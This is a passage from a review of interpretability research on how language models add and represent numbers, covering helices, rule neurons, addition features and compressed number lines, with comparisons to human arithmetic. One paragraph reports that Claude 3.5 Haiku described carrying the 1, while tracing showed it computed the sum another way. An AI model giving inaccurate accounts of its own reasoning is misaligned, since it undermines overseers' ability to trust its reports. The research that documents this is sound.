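Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the current token's vector. The MLP has thousands of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the vector and adds something to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to find which of these parts matter for addition in GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27.

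The model first forms a helix for each number at that number's token. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copies both helices to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads had 84 per cent of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly copied the two numbers, five passed the finished sum to the output, and four did some of both. The MLPs mattered more, and patching 11 of the 28 had 95 per cent of the effect of patching them all. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's hidden state better than 27 principal components did.

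The division at layer 19 also appears in single neurons. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 respond mostly to waves in a and b separately, while later neurons respond mostly to waves in a + b. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with fitted waves and lines, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

This is strong evidence that GPT-J starts with a helix for each number and ends with one for the sum, but weaker evidence for how it gets from the first two to the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the cosine formula, but they could not isolate that calculation, and the Pizza algorithm would also turn two sets of circles into a third. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and think Llama probably uses a modified method.

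GPT-J can make the same addition error as a person for an unrelated reason. When it gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent. A person who says that 36 + 59 is 85 has probably forgotten to carry the 1. If GPT-J made the same mistake, its answers would be 10 too low more often when the units add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They trace the errors to the last stage, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, much as in the table above. The scores also tend to fall as the answers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

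### Rules in single neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic in language models into work that finds algorithms and work that finds heuristics, or rules of thumb. The main paper in the second group is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, who studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. Kantamneni and Tegmark later studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too.

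Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68 = 158 by combining small effects from different neurons. One neuron is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. The model picks 158 because it matches more of these conditions than any other answer and so gets the highest total score.

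Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for accurate arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one type of rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from unrelated rules.

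The researchers conclude that the models neither memorise every sum nor follow a robust algorithm. In their view, an algorithm would work for all numbers, while a collection of rules can fail when the rules give the right answer too little support. When the models answered incorrectly, the rule neurons had raised the correct answer's score by less than they did on problems the models got right. The researchers had first suspected that too few rules covered the failed problems, but those problems had slightly more rule neurons than the ones answered correctly.

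The rules also don't seem to be left over from an early stage of learning. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, starting with the first that could do arithmetic well. The final set of rule neurons built up gradually. In every copy, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

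Many of these rules can also be described as waves. A neuron that responds to every even number has a period of 2, and one that responds to numbers ending in 6 has a period of 10. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 has a single broad peak, which long waves can approximate. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

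The two accounts disagree about whether neurons must work together. The Clock algorithm requires all the neurons with the same period to coordinate so that their combined output points to the right angle, while a collection of independent rules doesn't. Tests that switch off one type of neuron don't settle this, because both accounts predict that removing the neurons for even numbers, for example, will make the model's addition less accurate.

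### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Zhou and colleagues had earlier described addition as a task split between long and short waves. In their example, 15 + 93, the long waves raise the scores of all the numbers around 108, and the short waves then pick out 108 from its neighbours. The long waves can therefore be slightly off without causing an error.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar division when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a simplified stand-in for the model's MLPs that is made of features. Features are patterns of activity that people can usually label by looking at what triggers them. The researchers then followed which features influenced which others during the addition.

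One path combines features for "about 36" and "about 60" into a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other combines features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 into a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give the answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. The model does not need to carry the 1, because the rough estimate already includes the units. If the estimate were off by more than five, this method would produce an error of 10, like the errors GPT-J makes.

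The researchers checked the paths by suppressing features in the real model. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This may not mean that the model added 9 to itself, because suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Suppressing the feature that combines 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over about five numbers.

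The combining feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A model needs such entries because a simple neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. One such neuron can't respond to every pair of numbers that adds up to 5 and to no other pairs. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, since those two pairs contain the same four inputs. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

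The same entry is also active outside ordinary sums. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

Anthropic's researchers regard these features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm, but some, including those for sums that begin with 9 or 95, are hard to describe as waves. The researchers also chose the labels themselves, and the stand-in reproduces the real model imperfectly, so the two paths are probably a simplification.

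### A shared adding mechanism

The best evidence for coordination between neurons comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, August's number, to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of their own and could move six steps along that circle.

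Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between the two kinds of problem. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from 6 + 8 into any question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, which is the same kind of ambiguity as between 95 and 195. They suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it works with months.

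The adding seems to happen mainly in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group affects only the circle with the same period. When the model is asked what time it will be four hours after 18:00, each group's outputs add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on its circle.

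This largely reconciles the two camps. Examined alone, one of the neurons seems to follow a rule, since it might be active when one of the numbers being added is even and the other is odd, but together the neurons in a group do what the Clock algorithm requires. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons of period 2, the model became less certain and gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the opposite parity.

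They also found a possible source for the multiplication in the cosine formula. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs computes two values from the vector and multiplies them. In questions about times, one value for a neuron of period 5 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. About 17 of the 28 neurons separate the two inputs this way for months, weekdays and hours. In ordinary addition, though, both values respond to both numbers, so the formula remains unconfirmed. Feucht and colleagues also had to make the waves ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers, which suggests that the waves are only part of the mechanism.

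A much smaller network also reuses one adding mechanism. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular sums in which letters could stand for numbers. It learned to look up the letters' values, then pass them to the same MLP it used for plain numbers.

All these circuits come from models far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021, Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model from 2024, and even Feucht and colleagues, writing in May 2026, studied a Llama model from 2024. Kantamneni and Tegmark think models of other sizes may learn other algorithms. The circuits also describe only how a model adds when it answers in one step. A current model can write out its working before it answers, and may then add column by column, regardless of how its layers add each pair of digits.

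### How people add

Adults usually remember the answer to a sum like 6 + 9. In *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition*, Guy Groen and John Parkman (1972) found that first graders took about 400 milliseconds longer to answer each time the smaller number went up by one, as if they started from the larger number and counted up. Adults took only about 20 milliseconds longer, which is too little time to count one more. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults recall most answers and occasionally fall back on counting.

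Adults are slower and less accurate on sums with larger numbers, such as 9 + 7, than on sums such as 3 + 2. This problem-size effect arises partly because adults don't recall every answer from memory. In *Selection of Procedures in Mental Addition*, LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz (1996) asked adults how they had solved each single-digit sum, and the adults reported using a method other than recall about three times in ten. For example, they might turn 9 + 7 into 10 + 6. These methods take longer than recall, and people use them more on larger sums.

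A person who adds 36 and 59 in columns has to remember the carried 1 while adding 3 and 5. People are slower and make more errors on sums that need a carry, particularly when they have to remember something else at the same time.

People can also estimate a sum without working it out. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues taught sums to Russian-English bilinguals in one of their two languages. Participants later gave exact answers faster in the language they had learned the sums in, but the language made no difference when they only had to choose the closer of two estimates. This fits the triple-code model, which has separate verbal and magnitude codes. Brain damage can also impair exact addition while leaving some ability to estimate. In 1991, Dehaene and Cohen described a patient who could tell that 2 + 2 = 9 was wrong, but not that 2 + 2 = 5 was.

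### What people and models share

Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths resemble this division between estimates and exact facts. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which was roughly right but not exact, a little like the patient's judgements. But the two parts work together differently in Claude, which needs the estimate to get the tens digit of an exact answer. People can estimate a sum without calculating it, and a person who adds in columns gets the tens digit from exact facts and the carry.

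The memorised facts differ in a similar way. A person who remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 knows both digits of the answer, including the 1 that has to be carried. Claude's feature for the same pair supplies only the 5. Like a person, though, Claude uses its memorised fact widely, including to work out the year of a journal volume.

GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all make more mistakes when the numbers are larger, which looks like the problem-size effect in people. People show this effect at least partly because they switch to slower methods, while in GPT-J it seems to come from a general bias toward smaller answers. Response times can't be compared directly, because a model that answers in one step uses the same number of layers for 3 + 2 as for 67 + 48.

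Some of these differences may come from how the models split numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people learn at school depend on separating a number into digits, while the models they studied read several digits as one token. A model that reads and writes one digit at a time might use a procedure closer to column addition. However, it would normally have to write the tens digit before the units digit, so it would need to work out the carry from the units before writing the tens.

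Claude described carrying the 1, as a person would, but when researchers traced the answer Claude had just given, they found that it came from the same two paths as the answer to the bare sum. People can also misreport their own methods, though there is independent evidence that they carry, because sums that need a carry take them longer.

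## Do language models also have a compressed number line?

The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J combines a straight line with circles, and their formula spaces numbers evenly along the line. Researchers who have studied the line on its own disagree about its spacing. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, used linear probes to read the values of numbers from hidden states. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found that the spacing was closer to logarithmic and compared it to the human mental number line. In the March 2026 preprint, Cacioli reported that logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in every layer analysed.

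Part of this dispute is only about the word "linear".

### What the linear probes read

Zhu and colleagues asked two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B to add two numbers of two to ten digits. They trained every probe to predict log₂ n instead of n, because fitting a probe directly to values from 10 to almost ten billion gives erratic results. On the probes' logarithmic scale, every doubling covers the same distance.

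"Linear" in Zhu and colleagues' title therefore describes the probe, not the spacing of the numbers. Their results don't conflict with a logarithmic code, but Cacioli treats them as evidence for an evenly spaced one and reconciles the two by arguing that a logarithmic curve looks straight over a short stretch. The results don't favour logarithmic spacing over even spacing either, because Zhu and colleagues did not train a probe on plain values for comparison. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also used probes trained on log₂ n and has the same limitation.

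The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms, but a model could produce this correlation by storing only how many digits each number has. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, length alone accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in their logarithms. The first layer of Llama 2 7B seemed to contain little more than the digit count, because the probe made similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. Predictions were better in the middle layers, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1 per cent of the true number.

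To check that the probes were picking up more than the number of digits, Zhu and colleagues trained a second set to predict random numbers with as many digits as the real ones. These probes could learn only the number of digits, and they did worse than the first set. The hidden states therefore contain some further information about magnitude, though not enough for a linear probe to recover the exact number.

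### An index of compression

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the spacing between number representations directly. They used groups of numbers centred on powers of ten, starting with 1 to 20 and including 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt gave three examples of a number equal to itself, followed by a new number and an equals sign. They recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign and kept only the cases in which the model correctly repeated the number.

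They then reduced each hidden state to a position on a line by using the first principal component. For each group they calculated the average position, and they fitted the gaps between successive groups with the formula

gap i = α · βⁱ.

The scaling index, β, is the factor by which the gap changes each time the numbers become ten times larger. On an evenly spaced line, the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the gap from 100 to 1,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line, the two gaps are equal, so β is 1. A β below 1 means the line is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

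The index, β, ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in Llama 3.2 1B. Even the higher values are much closer to logarithmic than to linear, although AlQuabeh and colleagues describe them as closer to linear. If the position of a number n is proportional to n^p, then β = 10^p, so a β of 1.33 corresponds to a p of only 0.12. An evenly spaced line has a p of 1.

Partial least squares, a supervised method that looks for the direction most closely related to the numbers' values, gave a different result. The index was higher on this direction in every model, ranging from 1.15 in GPT-2 Large to 14.87 in Mistral 7B, although the Mistral figure had a standard deviation of 8.28.

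AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that the supervised method distorts the spacing because it fits a direction to the values it is given. They gave it plain values, not logarithms, so it would tend to favour directions that spread out the largest numbers. This is a reasonable explanation, but the principal component captured only 31 to 60 per cent of the variation in the hidden states, so much of how the numbers differ lies in other directions. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, found a similar result in embeddings from several providers. Linear models could reconstruct the numbers closely (R² of at least 0.95), but principal components explained less than 40 per cent of the variation.

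A few groups in a space with thousands of dimensions can have almost any spacing, depending on the direction in which it is measured. The index for a single direction is therefore not enough to determine how the model as a whole spaces numbers.

### Magnitude or length?

Another problem is that the groups differ in the average length of their numbers. The group from 81 to 120 contains 19 two-digit numbers and 21 three-digit numbers, an average of 2.525 digits. The group from 981 to 1,020 averages 3.525 digits, and the average rises by exactly one digit with each later group. A model that stored only a number's length would therefore have an index of almost exactly 1, the value for a logarithmic line.

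AlQuabeh and colleagues tested for this by replacing the numbers with random letter strings of matching lengths. If the pattern comes from magnitude, the letters should not produce it. The table compares the numbers and the letter strings using the first principal component. "Order" is a rank correlation that equals 1 if the line keeps all the numbers in order or, for letter strings, puts them in order of length.

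| Model | Order, numbers | Order, letters | Index, numbers | Index, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 0.16 |

In Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 Large, the letter strings were much less well ordered than the numbers, which suggests that length alone does not explain the number line in those models. In Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings gave almost the same result as the numbers, and in Mistral 7B they were also ordered by length. The numbers in Llama 3.1 8B were so poorly ordered that their index means little. With the supervised method, the letter strings had an index between 0.88 and 0.97 in five of the six models, so strings with no magnitude looked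 more logarithmic than the numbers did.

AlQuabeh and colleagues emphasise that a single direction captured more of the variation for numbers than for letters. But the numbers in each group share digits, and this alone could make them cluster more tightly. Those from 981 to 1,020, for example, nearly all begin with 98, 99, 100 or 101, while random strings of the same length have no characters in common.

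The control therefore rules out a pure length code in some models, but not all. A better test would compare numbers of the same length, such as 200, 400 and 800. The same researchers did something similar when they asked models for the birth years of famous people, most of which presumably have four digits. The index was 0.50 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it does not have the same meaning here because they used groups of equal size instead of powers of ten. A logarithmic line is also almost evenly spaced over a range such as 1600 to 2000, so an index this low would need another explanation.

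### Distances among 26 numbers

Cacioli measured distances in the whole space to avoid choosing a direction. The main part of the study used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, meaning versions trained further to follow requests. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The 26 test numbers were 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Each appeared in five sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity". Cacioli averaged the five hidden states at the number's token, then calculated the distance between every pair of numbers. Cacioli did the same for 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 lengths, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

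In both models, logarithmic distances matched the measured distances better than plain differences did for numbers, durations and lengths, in all 16 layers of the second half of each network. For numbers in the best layers of Llama, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 with plain differences. The abstract gives a range of 0.68 to 0.96 across all 96 combinations of model, type of quantity and layer. The lower end of that range is uncertain because elsewhere the preprint gives 0.68 as the lowest R², a different measure.

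When Cacioli fitted a power function to the distances between numbers, the best exponent was about 0.01, which makes the function nearly logarithmic. Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added after registering the study, had the same exponent, though its correlations reached only 0.79 before the final layer. Llama 3 8B showed the pattern as clearly without instruction tuning as with it, so the model must have learned it from ordinary text.

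The number of digits explains less in Cacioli's study than it might in the study by AlQuabeh and colleagues. The logarithm of a number accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distance that the number of digits did not explain, while the number of digits accounted for 8 to 15 per cent of the variation that the logarithm did not explain. Cacioli also tested 26 nouns that were about as common as the numbers, and their distances did not show this pattern.

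Marjieh and colleagues also found that logarithmic distance fit better than plain difference, using a different method and a much larger set of numbers. A combination of logarithmic distance and edit distance explained 72.6 per cent of the variation in the similarity ratings they collected from models, compared with 56.7 per cent when they replaced logarithmic distance with plain difference. Since they used every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, their result doesn't depend on a particular choice of test numbers.

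### Logarithmic, or even within each length?

Compression is a safer conclusion than an exact logarithm. Cacioli acknowledges that a rank correlation can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth forms of compression, and that the study did not test piecewise linear functions.

Suppose a model spaced numbers evenly from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000, and gave each range the same length. With the 26 test numbers, this line would be hard to distinguish from a logarithmic one, because positions on it would correlate at 0.99 with the numbers' logarithms. But 55 would lie exactly halfway between 10 and 100, whereas the halfway point on a logarithmic line is about 32.

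Two findings suggest that the apparent compression in language models may come at least partly from jumps where the number of digits changes. The first principal component of GPT-J rises in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99, then jumps at 100. A logarithmic curve bends noticeably over that range, so the line doesn't look straight just because the range is short. Cacioli later looked for jumps where the number of digits changes in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*. In all six models tested, pairs of numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were further apart than their logarithms predicted. There was no such jump at 15, and hardly any at 150.

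In that study, a logarithmic line alone fitted the distances between numbers from 4 to 20 well, with best correlations of 0.60 to 0.93. It fitted poorly for numbers from 70 to 130, with best correlations of 0.14 to 0.44. Adding a jump at 100 raised these to between 0.32 and 0.68. The natural logarithms of 70 and 130 differ by only 0.62, compared with 6.9 for 1 and 1,000, so other differences between the numbers affect the distances more. A clear logarithmic pattern over three powers of ten is therefore weak evidence of how a model arranges numbers of similar size.

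The number of tokens does not fully explain the jumps. In Llama 3, 9 and 10 are each a single token, yet there was still a jump between them. The study also found no jump between temperatures on either side of the boundary between cold and hot. This suggests that the extra distance comes from how numbers are written rather than from a general tendency to sort quantities into categories.

### From distances to choices

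If a model compares numbers on a compressed number line, its accuracy should depend on the ratio between them, as people's does. Modern models rarely make mistakes when comparing two short numerals, so Cacioli made the task less direct by asking, for example, whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" was larger. The ratio between the quantities varied from 1.05 to 3.

| Model | Accuracy | Weber fraction | Better predictor of accuracy |
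|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | ratio |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | plain difference |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | ratio |

The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within the 0.10 to 0.25 range that Cacioli gives for people, but the estimates are very imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen.

Llama's answers also don't closely match those of a system with a noisy number line. A logarithmic line with a Weber fraction of 0.20 predicts accuracy of about 57 per cent at a ratio of 1.05 and almost 100 per cent at a ratio of 3, but Llama scored 75.2 and 89.2 per cent. Since it did better than predicted on the hardest pairs and worse on the easiest, many of its errors probably have another source, such as misreading an expression. The ratio does affect its answers, but a Weber fraction in the human range is weak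 evidence that it compares quantities as people do.

Mistral got only 50 per cent right when it compared ordinary numerals, because it nearly always chose the option in the same position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has a logarithmic number line but cannot use it to produce its answers. However, in another experiment in the same preprint, Llama and Mistral both scored at least 97.6 per cent on numeral comparisons, and Mistral scored at least 99.9 per cent in the later study. The wording of the prompt is therefore a more likely cause of the 50 per cent score.

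For durations and lengths, both main models performed at chance although their distances were also logarithmic. The options mixed units, so a model might have to compare a year with 200 days. Cacioli found that the models placed equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, further apart than different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had registered a plan to switch to a single unit if this happened, but did not run that version. The models may therefore have failed at converting units rather than at comparing quantities.

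### The predictions that failed

Cacioli registered seven hypotheses, and only the one about logarithmic distances held in both main models. Five did not, including the prediction that accuracy would depend on ratio. The remaining one could not be evaluated because the models performed at chance on durations and lengths.

One of the failures provides little evidence about compression. Cacioli predicted that "precision", defined as one divided by the distance between neighbouring test numbers, would fall as numbers grew. It fell for numbers in Llama but not in Mistral. But on a logarithmic line, this measure depends heavily on which numbers are in the test. It is 9.5 between 9 and 10 but only 2.5 between 10 and 15, because the second pair has a larger ratio.

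A follow-up study, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026), raises a similar difficulty. In people and animals, estimates of larger quantities vary more, roughly in proportion to the quantity. Cacioli used the first study's data to test whether hidden states follow the same pattern, measuring how far each number's five hidden states, one from each sentence, spread around their average. If the spread grew in proportion to the number n, it would scale as n to the power of 1. In all three models, the power was instead between −0.03 and −0.05, meaning that the spread shrank slightly as the numbers grew.

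As shown earlier, a logarithmic number line needs only constant noise (a power of 0) to produce Weber's law, and the measured spread is close to that. Cacioli concludes that the models share the spacing of biological number systems but have the opposite pattern of noise. That conclusion compares the spread with a power of 1, which is the prediction for an evenly spaced line.

The difference is larger along the main direction of magnitude, where the power was −0.19 for the instruction-tuned Llama. At that rate, the states for 1,000 would be only about a quarter as spread out as those for 1, so two large numbers would be easier to tell apart than two small ones with the same ratio. No such effect is known in people. However, the spread comes from differences between five sentences, not from random noise, and Cacioli found that it was greatest for the numbers most common in text.

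### Pushing a number along the line

Cacioli tested whether the models use the line by training a probe to find the direction of increasing magnitude and pushing hidden states along it. In the registered version, the models compared ordinary numerals. They were already so accurate that the push had almost no room to change their answers, and the prediction failed. Cacioli then repeated the experiment with the harder expressions.

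In layer 5 of Llama, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 for pushes in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the change was about 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for random pushes. (One of the preprint's tables gives the 1.1 figure as 0.1, which doesn't fit the reported ratio of 1.2.) In Mistral, the effect also fell, from 1.1 points in an early layer to 0.1 in a late one, but the late effect was still more than twice that of a random push, so the contrast between layers is less clear than in Llama.

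The later study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found the same mismatch in Llama for the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. Pushing the hidden states along that direction affected the model's confidence more than 30 times as much in layer 5 as in layer 16.

These effects are small even in early layers, and the probe was fitted to so few numbers in so many dimensions that many other directions would have fitted equally well. Cacioli checked that the chosen direction was close to the first principal component, but a model could use magnitude encoded in another direction, or through a calculation that a push along a straight line does not affect.

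There is also a simpler explanation for the weak effect in late layers. When Zhu and colleagues patched Mistral's hidden states at the number tokens, the effect was large before layer 14 and small after layer 20. Patching at the last token of the prompt showed the opposite pattern. By the later layers, the information needed for the answer has already been passed on from the number tokens. A clear number line may remain at those tokens but no longer contribute to the answer.

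Zhu and colleagues had more success when they changed the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They pushed it along the direction their probe had found for the answer to a sum of four-digit numbers. Doing this in layers 14 to 19 made Mistral give a larger answer in 73 per cent of cases, far more often than their comparison interventions did. In one example, the answer to 2,936 + 3,519 changed from 6,455 to 12,515. They counted any larger number as a success, so the result shows that the model uses something related to magnitude, but not that it can use a position on the line to produce an exact number.

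Researchers also disagree about which layers have the clearest number line. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* reports that numbers are best ordered in the earliest layers and then become less ordered in two stages. Cacioli found the strongest logarithmic pattern in later layers. The two studies used different measures, and numbers could become less ordered overall while the distances between widely separated numbers still followed a logarithmic pattern.

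### A line and circles in the same vector

Cacioli presents the logarithmic line partly as a way to settle the dispute with researchers who found circles. But a vector with thousands of dimensions has room for both. Suppose that a model gives each number n one coordinate equal to ln n, and two more that place it on a circle of radius 1 and period 10:

[ln n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)].

The numbers 40 and 50 are at the same point on the circle, so the distance between them is just the difference in their logarithms, 0.22. But 40 and 45 are on opposite sides of the circle, so they are 2.0 apart even though they are closer in value.

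| Pair | Logarithmic line only | Line and circle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 41 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 40 and 45 | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| 40 and 50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 40 and 80 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40 and 400 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A researcher who tested only 40, 50, 80 and 400 would find a perfect logarithmic line and no sign of the circle. Cacioli's test numbers are similar, since all those above 10 except 15 are multiples of ten. Sixteen of the 26 numbers end in 0 and would share the same position on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so these circles would add nothing to the distance in 120 of the 325 pairs. The circles could still affect pairs that include the numbers from 1 to 9, but Cacioli did not test for this.

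Cacioli planned to search for repeating patterns only if the line fitted badly, with an R² below 0.20 in most layers for some combination of model and type of quantity. This never happened, so the search wasn't run. In the preprint, Cacioli takes this as a sign that no repeating code was left to explain. But a good fit shows only that the line accounts for most of the variation among these numbers. Even in the best layers of Llama, where R² was 0.83 to 0.88, circles might explain some of the remaining variation.

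The later study is more informative because one of its sets contained every whole number from 4 to 20. In that set, the measured distances matched logarithmic distance with a jump at 10, and the best correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.96. Large circles of period 2, 5 or 10 should have disrupted this pattern, such as by bringing 4 close to 14. If the models place these numbers on such circles, the circles are probably small compared with the line. Small circles could still matter, because a later layer can use a few directions and ignore the rest.

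The digit probes of Levy and Geva and the waves that Štefánik and colleagues found are direct evidence for circles in the same families of models, but neither result conflicts with a compressed line. The helix for GPT-J combines a line with circles, but its line is evenly spaced and the fit covers only numbers below 100, a range too narrow to show how the model spaces numbers over several powers of ten. To settle the question, researchers would need to fit both a line and circles to runs of consecutive numbers at several magnitudes, and compare an evenly spaced line, a logarithmic line and one with jumps.

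When models have to produce an exact number, their representations of individual digits seem to matter more than the number line. Levy and Geva tried to make Llama 3 8B produce a specific number by shifting its internal representation along a line, as Zhu and colleagues had done, but this worked less than 1 per cent of the time. Their edits to the circular representations of digits worked far more often.

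Zhu and colleagues found something similar in Mistral, which processes numbers one digit at a time. At the 3 in 1234, a probe can read the value 123 from the hidden state. If the model used that value, replacing the state with the one from the third digit of 9999 should change the number to 9994. Instead, the model answered as if only the third digit had changed, making the number 1294.

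## Do language models compare and judge numbers as people do?

In people, the main sign that a comparison is hard is a longer response time. Response time is uninformative for language models, as noted earlier, and so is accuracy on plain numerals, because most recent models almost never choose the wrong number. Researchers have instead used measures such as the similarity of number vectors, the model's own similarity ratings, its confidence, and its errors on comparisons made harder by unusual notation. How humanlike the models appear depends a good deal on which measure researchers use.

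### Similarity in place of response time

Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the distance, size and ratio effects in BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2, T5 and BART, which were small models even then, with 110 to 140 million parameters each. They gave the models the numbers 1 to 9 as digits, words and capitalised words, and recorded the vectors at every layer. They measured how similar two vectors were by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They assumed that the more similar two numbers' vectors are, the longer it would take to tell which number is larger.

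On this assumption, a distance effect means that similarity falls as numbers get further apart. Shah and colleagues averaged the similarities of all pairs at each distance and fitted a straight line, which explained 95 per cent of the variation on average (an R² of 0.95). For the size effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs with the same smaller number and fitted a straight line, with an average R² of 0.65. The fit was good for digits (0.84) but not for words (0.60) or capitalised words (0.52). For the ratio effect, they fitted a falling exponential curve, with an average R² of 0.79. Versions of the models with about three times as many parameters gave slightly lower R² values.

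Shah and colleagues call the representations surprisingly human-like, although they add that they don't suggest the models process numbers as people do.

### What eight averages can show

The distance result rules out a single circle of period 10 as the main source of the similarities between single digits in these models. On such a circle, 9 is closer to 1 than 4 is, and the same test would give an R² of only 0.14.

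But the test can't establish how a number line is spaced. If similarity falls steadily with distance along the line, evenly spaced numbers give an R² of 1.00 and logarithmically spaced numbers give 0.99. The test also reduces the 36 pairs formed by the nine numbers to eight averages, the last of which comes from a single pair, 1 and 9. Averaging hides how much individual pairs depart from the trend.

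The size test has a more serious flaw. It groups pairs by their smaller number, when it should compare pairs that are equally far apart. The number 1 is paired with 2 to 9, at an average distance of 4.5, while 8 is paired only with 9, at a distance of 1. Pairs with a small number would therefore look easier to tell apart even if the numbers were evenly spaced. An evenly spaced line, which has no size effect, would get an R² of 1.00, and a logarithmic line would get 0.88. A better test would use only neighbouring numbers, from 1 and 2 up to 8 and 9.

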